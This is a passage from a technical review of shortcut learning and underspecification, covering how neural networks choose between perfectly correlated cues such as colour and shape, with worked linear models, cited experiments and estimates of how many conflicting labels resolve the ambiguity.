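Lee and colleagues also tested two methods designed for strong but imperfect correlations. JTT trains a network, finds the examples it gets wrong and trains again with more weight on those. Group DRO concentrates on the combination of label and cue with the highest loss. JTT reached 26.5% and Group DRO reached 47.1%. The researchers point out that both methods depend on giving extra weight to exceptions to the correlation, and this training set had none. Because just two combinations remained, Group DRO could only shift weight between the two classes.

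Group DRO's results on celebrity photographs differed sharply between two pairs of correlated attributes. Its worst-group accuracy was 83.7% when the label was wavy hair, which always went with high cheekbones in training, and 21.7% when the label was heavy makeup, which always went with big lips. The higher figure is consistent with the argument that the training data can't identify the cue that deployment needs. With two classes, an answer that is right about the hair in a conflicting photograph is wrong about the cheekbones, so the same network would get at most 16.3% of each conflicting group right if deployment needed cheekbones instead. It seems to be chance that Group DRO favoured the labelled attribute in the first pair and the other attribute in the second.

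### Domain labels

A domain label records where an example comes from, such as the hospital or the camera. Many methods for out-of-distribution generalisation use these labels to look for cues that predict the class equally well in every domain. But if the domains in the toy example are the three colours, the domain label is "red" exactly when the class is 1. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that the domain labels are then a copy of the task labels. Each domain contains only one class, so these methods cannot compare the relation between shape and class across domains.

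Domain labels can settle the choice when the domains differ in the right way. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give an example that also extends the identification problem beyond diagonal data. They use digits with two shapes and two colours, and a label that matches the shape in 75% of examples and the colour in 85%. Two different histories could have produced this dataset:

- **Shape is stable.** Shape matches the label 75% of the time everywhere, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
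- **Colour is stable.** Colour matches the label 85% of the time everywhere, while shape matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

If we mix the two environments in equal parts and discard the record of which example came from where, the two histories give identical data. In both, shape and colour are right together in 63.75% of examples, only colour is right in 21.25%, only shape is right in 11.25% and neither is right in 3.75%. Lin and colleagues then tested several methods in a new environment where the unstable cue matched the label only 10% of the time:

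| Method | Uses environment labels | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

LfF learns from the mistakes of a deliberately biased network, and EIIL uses such a network to guess the environments. Each method without environment labels did well on one version and badly on the other. IRM, which uses environment labels to look for features on which the same final classifier is best in every environment, did well on both. Lin and colleagues also prove that, for any such mixture of environments, a different process with different stable features could have produced the same inputs and labels.

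This example also shows that exceptions to the correlation don't always identify the stable cue. Colour and shape conflict in almost a third of the examples, but the label matches colour in some of these and shape in others. In the digit experiment by Eulig and colleagues, the label always matched the wanted cue in the 5% of exceptions that corrected the networks.

### Models that pass the same test and behave differently

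D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for the same problem in models for practical use. They call a whole training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They trained the same model several times, changing only an arbitrary detail such as the random starting point, and checked that the resulting models scored alike on the usual test. They then compared the models on stress tests, which are designed to reveal how a model reaches its answers.

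This can happen in a simple epidemic model. Early in an outbreak, the number of infections grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long people stay infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 per day and D is 10 days, and also if β is 0.4 per day and D is 5 days. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first and about 15% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues show two fits whose peaks differ by orders of magnitude. The fitting procedure returned one or the other depending on its starting value for D.

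The closest case to a diagonal dataset comes from genetics. People often inherit neighbouring genetic variants together, so each variant in a cluster predicts a trait about as well as the others, and researchers commonly keep only one per cluster. D'Amour and colleagues made 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from different choices of variants, using mostly British data. The predictors were about equally accurate on British test data but varied far more on people in the "non-British" group. The rank correlation between their scores on the two groups was only 0.135, so the British scores were of little use for picking the predictor that would work best elsewhere. The standard rule for choosing variants did no better than a random choice.

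They found similar results with neural networks:

| Models | Usual test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ResNet-50 image networks | 75.9% accuracy, standard deviation 0.1 points | pixelated photographs: 19.7%, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| 30 BiT image networks, larger and pretrained on more data | 86.2%, standard deviation 0.1 points | altered contrast: 46.2%, standard deviation 1.9 points |
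| 100 BERT language models scoring how similar two sentences are | correlation with human scores 0.87 to 0.90 | correlation of the model's gender associations with the share of women in each job: 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 15 models predicting kidney injury from hospital records | precision-recall score 34.6 to 36.6 | shifted times of day and fewer blood tests: lower and more widely spread scores |

The BiT networks are the best evidence here about scale. They were much more accurate than the smaller networks on every stress test, but they still differed from one another in ways that the usual test didn't reveal. The medical image results are weaker evidence. Ten networks for diagnosing eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera that was missing from training, but that test had only 287 images. Ten networks for skin conditions seemed to vary more on one skin type, in an analysis that D'Amour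 and colleagues call exploratory.

None of these training sets is strictly diagonal. The experiments also detect the problem only when repeated runs give different results, and runs can agree even when the data doesn't determine which cue a network uses. Scimeca and colleagues trained each network on coloured dSprites from ten random starts, and the networks kept relying on colour, so retraining would have suggested that there was no problem. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that their method underestimates the problem, since they mostly changed only the random seed.

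D'Amour and colleagues also distinguish underspecification from cases in which the wanted rule is less accurate on the training distribution. For example, a doctor's ink marks around a suspicious mole may contain information that the photograph of the skin lacks, so a network that ignores them loses accuracy. On a diagonal dataset, the wanted rule loses no accuracy because it already fits perfectly. In a preliminary example of this, a version of the kidney model trained without the time of day did just as well on the usual test. They conclude that developers should add requirements specific to the application. They don't expect averaging models to help reliably, since some of the models may be bad.

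### Simplicity, pretraining and class names

People do manage to guess the right rule from ambiguous examples, and so do some models. The usual explanation is that they start with expectations about which rules are likely. Bayes' rule shows what a diagonal dataset does to such expectations. The colour rule and the shape rule both give the observed labels with probability 1, so

P(colour | data) / P(shape | data) = P(colour) / P(shape)

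If the choice of pictures doesn't depend on the task, the odds are the same before and after seeing the data, however large the dataset is. A learner that ends up favouring colour therefore favoured it from the start.

One such preference is for simple rules. Scimeca and colleagues explain that it often helps networks to generalise when the test data resemble the training data, because a simple rule that fits many examples will probably fit similar ones too. It can do harm if the data change and the simplest cue stops working. The simplest cue is also not necessarily the one that people want. A preference for colour suits the first company, but the second would be better off with a network that learned shape more easily than colour.

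Pretraining is a richer source of expectations. A network may have been trained on millions of captioned photographs, including some of blue triangles with the word "triangle" in the caption. Mucsányi and colleagues argue that using a pretrained model brings its entire pretraining dataset into the development process, so the data as a whole may no longer be diagonal. But if both companies trained the same pretrained network on the same pictures, they would still get the same result. Pretraining can indicate what people usually mean by a class, which helps a company that wants that usual meaning.

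*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method for finding an unwanted factor that always accompanies the new task a pretrained model is learning. The paper is unusually open about the assumptions this requires. One is "Spurious means surprising", meaning that the unwanted factor is the one whose link to the task was unlikely under the pretrained model. This seems reasonable for a bad habit unrelated to the task, but it would fail if the wanted behaviour were the more surprising of the two.

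Meaningful class names break the second step of the argument. If the first company calls its classes "red", "green" and "blue" and the second calls them "circle", "triangle" and "square", the training sets are no longer the same. A person or a language model could use the names to classify a blue triangle correctly. An ordinary image classifier can't, because it receives only class numbers. A name may also be ambiguous. If every picture in the class "orange" shows an orange-coloured orange, the name could refer to the fruit or the colour.

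### The No Free Lunch theorems

The need for prior assumptions may be familiar from the No Free Lunch theorems, which show, roughly, that no learning algorithm does better than any other on average over all possible labelling rules. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains that this result concerns inputs outside the training set, where success depends on how well an algorithm's assumptions match the rules that occur in the real world. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) concludes more generally that no purely data-driven algorithm can succeed in all circumstances.

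The three-by-three grid is a small case of the theorem. Of the 729 rules that fit the training data, 243 put blue triangles in each of the three classes, so any answer a model gives for blue triangles is correct for exactly one third of the rules. The same is true of every other off-diagonal cell, so every model's score on the off-diagonal pictures averages 1/3 over the 729 rules.

The standard objection is that this average gives equal weight to rules that nobody would use. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) stresses that the theorems need a very strong assumption of this kind, under which the training labels carry no information about the label of any other input. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) agrees that a preference for simplicity gains nothing on average over all rules, but notes that this preference can do much better than chance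 if we expect the true rule to be fairly simple. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, go further and argue for one universal bias that would succeed on every problem with some structure.

This objection works well against the theorem, but it doesn't help with a diagonal dataset. The argument about the two companies needs only two rules, and both are simple, structured and useful. Excluding strange rules still leaves colour and shape. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that selecting training data at random helps, but a diagonal dataset is far from a random sample of the grid. Mucsányi and colleagues accordingly separate two problems. A learner needs some inductive bias even to generalise from the red circles it has seen to new red circles, and once it can do that, it still has to choose between the cues.

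### When the choice doesn't matter

If every input in deployment also comes from the diagonal, any rule that fits the training distribution gives the right answers. The two companies could use the same model for years without noticing that they wanted different things. Mucsányi and colleagues use this case to explain why a preference for simple cues has a good reputation, since the easiest cue works as well here as any other.

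A model that has learned the wrong cue makes more errors as the share of inputs on which the cues conflict grows. Suppose the task is to classify objects by shape, but a model classifies them perfectly by colour, and the two cues conflict in a share q of the inputs. The model's accuracy is then 1 − q, so if one object in a thousand has an unexpected colour, the model is 99.9% accurate. That may be good enough for sorting toys, but it is harder to accept if the exceptions are a particular group of people, such as the untreated patients whose collapsed lungs the X-ray network tended to miss.

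A company that relies on this has to be confident that the correlation will last, and its training data can't justify that confidence. It could check incoming inputs for conflicts between the cues, but only if it has a separate way to read both. Accuracy may not be the only concern. Scimeca and colleagues found that networks trained on diagonal sets of faces tended to use ethnicity more than age or gender. Using ethnicity to make decisions about people can be wrong even when it doesn't reduce accuracy.

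## Which cue a network prefers, and why

Every cue in a diagonal dataset predicts the labels equally well, yet networks trained on the dataset tend to rely on the same cue, even when they have different random starts or different architectures. A model with only two weights is enough to show how this can happen.

### A linear model with two copies of one signal

Let a signal s be either +1 or −1, and let the label y equal s. The model receives two copies of the signal at different strengths, x₁ = as and x₂ = bs, and predicts f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Each input alone predicts the label perfectly, so the dataset is diagonal. Gradient descent repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the squared error ½(f − y)².

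1. On the training data, f = us, where u = aw₁ + bw₂. The error is zero when u = 1.
2. Each step changes w₁ in proportion to a(1 − u) and w₂ in proportion to b(1 − u).
3. If both weights start at zero, they therefore stay in the ratio a : b throughout training.
4. Training ends at u = 1, which gives w₁ = a/(a² + b²) and w₂ = b/(a² + b²).
5. The share of the prediction that comes from the first cue is aw₁ = a²/(a² + b²), and the rest comes from the second.

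With a = 3 and b = 1, the weights are 0.3 and 0.1 and the shares are 0.9 and 0.1. If the first cue indicates +1 and the second −1, the prediction is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the model follows the first cue. Any weights with 3w₁ + w₂ = 1 have zero loss, including (0, 1), which ignores the first cue, but gradient descent ends at (0.3, 0.1) because that is the solution nearest to its starting point.

A cue can also be strong because it takes up more of the image. If nine pixels carry one cue and a single pixel carries the other, all at the same strength, the shares are again 0.9 and 0.1. A forest that fills most of a photograph has this advantage over a small bird.

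The shares depend on the optimiser and the starting point, but not on the size of the training steps, as long as training converges. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, divides each weight's steps by the size of its recent gradients, so here it would move both weights equally, to 0.25 each, giving shares of 0.75 and 0.25. A different starting point can reverse the preference. From (−0.2, 0.6), gradient descent ends at (0.1, 0.7), and the model follows the second cue when the two conflict.

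### Colour first, orientation last

Scimeca and colleagues looked for such preferences in a plain feed-forward network with five hidden layers, a convolutional network called ResNet20, and a vision transformer. A convolutional network scans an image with small filters, while a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another. The researchers trained each network from ten random starts on diagonal datasets and measured cue accuracy on the whole grid. They used Adam to train the feed-forward network and ResNet20, and ordinary stochastic gradient descent to train the transformer.

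On coloured dSprites, every kind of network preferred colour. Only ResNet20 made much use of the other cues, relying somewhat on size, less on shape and least on orientation.

Scimeca and colleagues then let colour vary freely, so that only the other three cues matched the label. Size became the preferred cue, and the order of the rest didn't change. Removing colour as a cue may therefore not be enough to make a network use shape.

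On the UTKFace photographs, all three kinds of network used ethnicity most, then gender, then age. The preference was weaker than the one for colour. When ethnicity no longer matched the label, the networks used gender most.

This order matters for fairness. Suppose a company wants to tell from photographs whether its customers are over 40, but the older people in its training set all belong to one ethnic group and the younger people to another. A network trained on these photographs would probably rely on ethnicity more than age. It would tend to misjudge younger people from the first group and older people from the second. Leaving ethnicity out of the annotations wouldn't help, because the network can detect it from the pixels. Scimeca and colleagues conclude that people need to intervene to keep such cues out of a model.

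They also suggest that the networks relied on skin colour, as they did on colour in dSprites. That is plausible, but ethnic groups in a photo collection can also differ in other visible ways, such as hairstyle, and the experiment doesn't separate these from skin colour. The result also comes from only one collection, with each cue reduced to two values.

Breaking the correlation between age and ethnicity would not remove every difference between groups. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that a model's preference for simplicity can harm some groups even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because one group may be more complex for the model than another.

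### Are the preferred cues simpler?

Scimeca and colleagues explain the order by the complexity of the cues. They define a cue's complexity as the Kolmogorov complexity of the simplest model that gets nearly all of its labels right. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. No program can compute this in general, so they counted parameters (adjustable values) instead. They trained ResNet20s of different widths on each dSprites cue and recorded the smallest one with a training error below 1%.

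To get from complexity to preference, they use a result about networks with random weights. The probability p(f) that such a network computes a particular function f has an upper limit that falls exponentially with the function's complexity K(f):

p(f) ≲ 2^(−cK(f) + d)

Here c and d are constants that don't depend on f, and c is positive. On this account, far more weight settings produce a network that uses colour than one that uses orientation, so training is more likely to end at a colour solution.

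They tested this by estimating the size of each solution's "basin of attraction", the region of starting weights from which training leads back to the same cue. They first trained a ResNet20 to follow one cue, using the full grid labelled by that cue. They then added random noise to its weights, trained it further and checked whether it still followed that cue. The more noise it took to change the cue, the larger the basin. Networks that followed colour returned to it even after a lot of noise, while those that followed other cues gradually switched to colour.

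| Cue | Smallest network that learned it | Rank in ResNet20's preference | Rank by basin size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 parameters | 1 | 1 |
| Size | 4,600 parameters | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 parameters | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 parameters | 4 | 4 |

The complexity order matches the preference order exactly, which is encouraging, but a random ordering of four cues would match one time in 24. The basin sizes match the preferences less well. Shape has a larger basin than size, although the network prefers size and can learn it with fewer parameters. If simple cues win because their solutions have larger basins, the basin order should match the preference order. It did for the faces, where the order was ethnicity, gender, age. But Scimeca and colleagues estimated complexity only for dSprites, so it is a guess that ethnicity is the simplest of the three.

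They also connected pairs of solutions by curved paths through weight space, along which the loss on the diagonal dataset stays close to zero. The network's favoured cue usually switched once along each path, and quickly. On the path from colour to orientation, the network favoured colour until close to the orientation end. They also found that the loss was flatter around the colour solution than around the orientation solution, but among the face cues it was steepest around the gender solution, even though the networks preferred gender to age.

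The number of parameters a cue needs is a rough substitute for program length, and it depends on the kind of network. A cue that needs few parameters in a convolutional network may need many in a transformer. The formula is also limited as an explanation because it concerns random weights, not trained ones, and implies only that complex functions are rare, not that every simple function is common.

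The linear model shows that training can prefer one cue even when both have the same amount of room. The weights (1/3, 0) use only the first cue and (0, 1) only the second. Every point on the line between them has zero loss, and the model switches cues exactly halfway. It also takes the same amount of noise to dislodge the model from either solution. Yet gradient descent from zero gives the first cue nine tenths of the prediction, because zero is much closer to the first solution.

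### Cues that are quick to learn

Another explanation is that networks use whichever cue they learn fastest. In Wolnitza and Dellen's dots-and-symbols experiment, where either cue alone predicted the label perfectly, the network needed 849 passes through the training data to learn the symbols alone, but only 95 to learn the dots alone. With both cues present, it finished in 46 passes and ignored the symbols. Wolnitza and Dellen suggest that the two solutions are equally good and that training ends at whichever it reaches first. They got similar results with one to ten hidden layers.

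The linear model behaves in much the same way. The prediction's error shrinks as e^(−9t) with only the first cue, where t is training time, as e^(−t) with only the second, and as e^(−10t) with both. When both are present, the first cue, which is stronger, removes most of the error before the second has had much effect on the weights.

Shah and colleagues define a cue's simplicity more exactly, by the number of straight pieces in the boundary between the classes. The simplest cue is a number that is negative for one class and positive for the other, so a single cut separates them. In a "slab" cue, the classes alternate in bands along the number line. With three bands, one class might be at 0 and the other at both −1 and +1, so separating them takes two cuts.

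A network with one hidden layer, trained on a one-cut cue and a three-band cue that each perfectly predict the label, provably relies almost entirely on the one-cut cue. If the input has d numbers, the weights on the one-cut cue are roughly √d times as large as those on the three-band cue. This happens roughly because, early in training, examples at +1 and −1 in the three-band cue push its weights in opposite directions and cancel out, while all examples push the weights on the one-cut cue the same way.

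Shah and colleagues got the same result with several architectures and optimisers. In one experiment, 249 five-band cues and a single one-cut cue all predicted the label perfectly. The networks used only the one-cut cue, and scrambling the other 249 made no difference. Networks trained without the one-cut cue learned the five-band cues and reached 100% accuracy, which shows that they were able to use them. Ensembles and adversarial training, in which a network trains on deliberately altered inputs, didn't get the networks to use the complex cues either.

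These results come from artificial data, and the preference may be less extreme elsewhere. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier work used such datasets because there was no general definition of a feature. They propose one and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the MNIST-CIFAR images, which pair a digit with a photograph. It reports that networks do generally attend to the photograph, judging by their highest-ranked internal components. Shah and colleagues found that swapping the photograph didn't change the answers, but both findings can be true because a network can represent a cue without using it.

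Hermann and Lampinen found that when two cues matched the label perfectly, colour was easier to recover than shape from the representations of both AlexNet and ResNet-50, and shape was easier than texture. The order was the same in the untrained networks, so it might be possible to predict a network's preference with little compute before training it. Training sometimes made the less preferred cue harder to recover than before training, even though that cue predicted the label perfectly.

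*Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes related research that found a bias towards simple functions in networks with random weights. That research attributes the bias to the networks' design, including activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

### When the easier cue predicts less well

A network can prefer an easy cue even when it predicts the label less well than a harder one. Hermann and Lampinen demonstrated this with strings of 32 zeros and ones. One half of the string contained an easy cue, which a single linear layer could extract, and the other half contained a hard cue, which required an exclusive-or computation that no linear layer can do. They made the hard cue match the label 90% of the time and varied how often the easy one did. The network preferred the easy cue even when it matched the label only 80% of the time.

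Shah and colleagues found a similar effect with a one-cut cue that was only 95% accurate and several seven-band cues that were perfect. The networks used only the one-cut cue and scored about 95% on new data, although 100% was possible. Their training accuracy was between 98% and almost 100%, so they had probably memorised many of the exceptions. The researchers tried many combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, but none solved the problem.

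In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. They generated inputs of 100 numbers from two hidden cues and varied each cue's availability by scaling its signal or passing it through extra nonlinear layers. Using both cues was reasonable because both carried some useful information, so they measured bias as the difference between the model's reliance on the more available cue and that of the best possible classifier.

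| Study | Easier cue | Accuracy of easier cue | Harder cue | Accuracy of harder cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermann and Lampinen | linear | 80% | exclusive-or | 90% |
| Shah and colleagues | one cut | 95% | seven bands | 100% |
| Hermann and colleagues | signal 64 times as strong | 85% | weaker signal | 90% |

In the first two studies, the networks relied mainly or entirely on the easier cue. In the third, they relied on it more than the best classifier would, and deeper networks were more biased.

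Hermann and colleagues found the same effect in pictures of a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label. A ResNet18 was biased towards the larger object, even when the smaller one was the better predictor. With Waterbirds pictures, a network became better at recognising birds on the wrong background when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or took away its colour. The cues in all these experiments are only partly correlated, so the results show that availability can influence which cue a network prefers even when the labels favour another.

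### Two results about linear networks

Hermann and colleagues also prove that a wide network with ReLU units is biased towards the more available of two equally predictive cues, while a linear network is unbiased. They measure bias by rescaling a cue and calculating how much the prediction function changes, apart from its overall size. In a linear network, rescaling changes only the overall size, so the measured bias is zero however unequal the cues are. The stronger cue can still contribute most of the prediction, as in the linear model above, where it contributed 90%. Their formula for the prediction function gives a cue of strength a the share a²/(a² + b²) when the other cue has strength b and predicts equally well.

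Linear networks also showed little bias in the experiments, where each cue was wrong for some examples. One combination of the two cues was therefore best, and a linear model could learn it however strong each cue was. A diagonal dataset has no single best combination.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, find that linear networks can favour shortcuts. They use the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how training changes a network's outputs. It divides the outputs into components, each with a number λ, and after training time t the error left in a component is

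e^(−ηλt) × its initial error

where η is the learning rate. Components with a large λ are learned first. Lim and colleagues show that when most examples share a shortcut, the shortcut has a large λ. It also keeps more influence after training if examples within each group vary enough. A popular explanation of shortcuts is that training maximises the margin, the distance between the examples and the decision boundary. The imbalance remained when they controlled the margin, so that can't be the only cause. Their main datasets had 95% correlation.

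A network may learn colour early because colour accounts for much of the difference between images. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that red and green account for 25% of the variation in a set of coloured digits, where colour matched the label 90% of the time. Networks may neglect fine detail because it accounts for little of the difference between images. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) finds that networks learn from a few low-frequency components, the broad variations across an image, even though the high-frequency ones predict the label better.

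Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a condition for when a network learns the spurious cue first:

βₛ(2α − 1) > β_c

Here βₛ and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and wanted cues, and α is the share of examples in which they agree. If they agree in 95% of examples, the spurious cue has to be about 11% stronger than the wanted one. In the diagonal case, where α = 1, it can be stronger by any amount. Fazla and Hashemi proved this for a simplified model, but they saw a similar pattern when they trained a ResNet50 on Waterbirds, where the network's response to the background settled much sooner than its response to the bird.

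### Why more data can change the preference

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, combine complexity and predictive accuracy in one theory. They compare training to finding the shortest description of the labels. The description has to include the model and a correction for whatever the model predicts badly:

total cost = L + N × D

L is the bits needed to describe the model, N is the number of examples and D is the average number of extra bits per label. A simple but unreliable cue has a low L and a high D, so its total description length, L + ND, is shorter than that of a more complex, reliable cue only when the dataset is small.

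Suppose shape predicts the label perfectly but takes 1,000 more bits to describe than colour. If colour is right 90% of the time, relying on it adds about 0.47 bits per label, so shape gives a shorter total description after about 2,100 examples. If colour is right 99% of the time, this takes about 12,400 examples. If colour is always right, D is zero for both cues and shape never gives a shorter total description. The theory therefore predicts that on a diagonal dataset the network keeps the simpler cue, however many examples it gets.

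Marty and colleagues estimate L by training the network on increasing amounts of data and adding up the extra errors it makes on new examples before it has learned the cue, rather than by counting parameters. A simple cue is then one that this network learns from few examples, which seems closer to what matters in training. They tested the theory on digits with partly reliable colours. The dataset sizes at which networks switched cues correlated at 0.976 with the predictions, although the switches were more gradual than the theory implies.

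More data didn't always make the networks rely on the wanted cue. In another version, the pictures also contained watermarks that predicted the label better than the digit did but took many examples to learn. The networks relied on the digit at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the watermarks when they had more data.

### Architecture and learning rate

Scimeca and colleagues tested three kinds of network, and the convolutional one relied least exclusively on colour. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (Suhail and Sethi, 2025) also found that convolutional networks depended least on a shortcut. Suhail and Sethi added a small white patch, whose position always matched the class, to images from four datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. All the networks were nearly perfect on test images with the patch and much worse on those without it. The drop was largest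 for vision transformers and smallest for convolutional networks, with plain feed-forward networks in between.

The test removes the patch instead of moving it to another class's position, so it doesn't put the two cues in conflict. A network that has learned both cues might still do badly because every training image had a patch.

*Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)* (Suhail, Goel and Sethi, 2026), a follow-up, suggests why transformers did so badly. It also tested transformers without positional encodings, which tell the network where each patch of the image came from. In its results, these transformers did nearly as well as the convolutional networks, which makes sense because the shortcut was a position. But its abstract describes them as especially prone to ignoring the image, so the finding needs checking.

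The evidence on learning rates also conflicts. Suhail and colleagues found that higher learning rates made networks rely more on the patch. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* reports the opposite for several datasets in which the cues are only partly correlated. It proposes that a high learning rate quickly makes a network confident, so examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer produce very large errors, which dominate training and reduce the network's reliance on the shortcut.

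The patch always matched the class, so there were no conflicting examples to push the networks away from it. This could explain why the studies disagree, but they also differ in their images, networks and tests. Training the same network at several learning rates, with and without a few conflicting examples, would test this explanation better.

### Pretraining and large vision models

Pretraining changes the starting weights, and changing those alone reversed the preference in the linear model. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining also shortens the descriptions of complex cues, so a pretrained network could switch to them with less data. If it made the description of shape shorter than that of colour, their theory would predict a preference for shape even on a diagonal dataset.

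Pretraining on ImageNet doesn't seem to remove the preference for backgrounds. Hermann and colleagues found that pretrained networks still relied on the background in Waterbirds, and that changing how available the background was still affected them. In *Large Learning Rates*, the worst-group accuracy of a pretrained Swin Transformer, a type of vision transformer, still depended on the learning rate when tested on celebrity photographs. The cues in both experiments were only partially correlated.

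ImageNet networks are also known to prefer texture to shape. Researchers test this with cue-conflict images, such as one with the shape of a cat and the texture of an elephant. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), standard networks such as ResNet-50 choose the texture in 70% to 80% of trials. Hermann and Lampinen found the reverse on their diagonal datasets, where the same architecture preferred shape.

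The training data could be responsible, since nobody controls how well shape and texture predict the labels in ImageNet. Hermann and Lampinen also used a different measurement, testing which cue a read-out could recover. They cite earlier work in which shape was easier than texture to recover from the convolutional layers of an ImageNet network. A network can therefore classify images by texture even when shape is easier to recover from its convolutional layers.

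Training with language may shift which cue a network prefers. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), ordinary image networks mostly followed texture on images with conflicting cues, while networks that also learned from language relied much more on shape.

Such comparisons usually report a "shape bias", which *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) defines as

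shape bias = answers matching the shape / (answers matching the shape + answers matching the texture)

The shape bias score leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. A model that follows shape in 60 of 100 pictures and texture in 30 has a shape bias of 67%, and so does one that follows shape in 10 and texture in 5. Cue accuracy would distinguish them. The same paper shows that the texture in some test images also contains outlines of the object it came from, so a model that appears to follow texture may be using shape. The score also depends on the background. *Visual Anagrams* found that removing the conflicting texture from the background raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on restyled images did.

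It is uncertain whether large vision models share the order of preference that Scimeca and colleagues found. Their networks were small and started from random weights. Cue-conflict tests on larger models mostly compare shape with texture, and texture wasn't one of the dSprites cues. Repeating the dSprites experiment with a large pretrained model would test this more directly.

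## Adding labelled examples in which the cues disagree

Labelling some off-diagonal examples is the most direct way to supply the information that a diagonal dataset lacks. The number of labels needed depends on what one already knows about the task.

Suppose the engineers know that the classes in the three-by-three grid depend on either colour or shape. One label on a blue triangle then shows which, because the label is class 3 if the classes depend on colour and class 2 if they depend on shape. (Class 1 would mean that the engineers were wrong.) One label is also enough for K cues if they all predict different classes for the same input, which is possible when K is at most L, the number of classes. With more cues than classes, each label can still divide the remaining cues into up to L sets, so the number of labels needed is log K to the base L, rounded up.

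If any rule is allowed, every off-diagonal cell needs a label. Labelling blue triangles doesn't help determine the label for green circles, because an arbitrary rule can give each cell any label. In the three-by-three grid, each new label leaves a third of the remaining rules, so the number of candidates falls from 729 to 243, 81, 27, 9, 3 and finally 1.

| Dataset | Labels needed if the task is one of the listed cues | Labels needed if any rule is allowed |
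|---|---|---|
| Toy grid, two cues of three values | 1 | 6 |
| Toy grid, three cues of three values | 1 | 24 |
| Four-picture collages, four cues of two values | 2 | 14 |
| Coloured dSprites, four cues of three values | 2 | 78 |

These counts assume that the labels are correct and that all pictures in a cell belong to the same class. A few wrong labels don't change much when the list is short. If annotators are wrong 5% of the time, and choose each of the two wrong classes equally often, a "class 2" label on a blue triangle favours shape over colour by 0.95 to 0.025, or 38 to 1. A second, independent label that agrees raises this to 1,444 to 1.

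### Why a few examples can fail in practice

A person who knows that the task is colour or shape needs only one label, but a network trained by gradient descent may hardly respond to it. The linear model with two copies of one signal shows why. Its inputs are x₁ = as and x₂ = bs, and on diagonal data any weights with aw₁ + bw₂ = 1 have zero loss. Suppose the label follows the second cue, and add one example in which the first cue indicates −1 and the second +1. The weights now have to satisfy two equations:

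aw₁ + bw₂ = 1 (diagonal examples)

−aw₁ + bw₂ = 1 (conflicting example)

Adding the equations gives bw₂ = 1, and subtracting them gives aw₁ = 0. The single conflicting example therefore determines both weights, and the first cue has no effect on the model's output.

The speed at which training gets there depends on the conflict share ρ. Take equal scales, a = b = 1.

1. The prediction is u = w₁ + w₂ on a diagonal example and v = w₂ − w₁ on a conflicting one. Both should be 1.
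2. The average loss is ½(1 − ρ)(1 − u)² + ½ρ(1 − v)².
3. Changing both weights by the same amount changes only u, and changing them by opposite amounts changes only v, so training corrects the two errors independently.
4. From zero weights, the errors after training time t are 1 − u = e^(−2(1−ρ)t) and 1 − v = e^(−2ρt).

The model therefore fits the conflicting examples (1 − ρ)/ρ times more slowly than the diagonal ones. This factor is 19 at ρ = 5%, 99 at 1% and 199 at 0.5%.

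The delay is longer when the unwanted cue is the stronger one. With a = 3, b = 1 and ρ = 1%, the prediction on a conflicting example first moves the wrong way, from 0 to about −0.75, as the model fits the diagonal examples. This prediction takes about 49 times as long to become positive as the diagonal prediction takes to get within 5% of its target.

Because this model has only two weights, it eventually has to learn the right rule. A large network can instead memorise the exceptions one by one. They then no longer add to the loss, so training doesn't push the network to give up the unwanted cue. Sagawa and colleagues found signs of this in three datasets. Their ordinary networks classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly in every combination of label and cue, including the rarest, but on new examples, accuracy in the worst combination was between 41% and 66%.

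### Methods that use attribute labels

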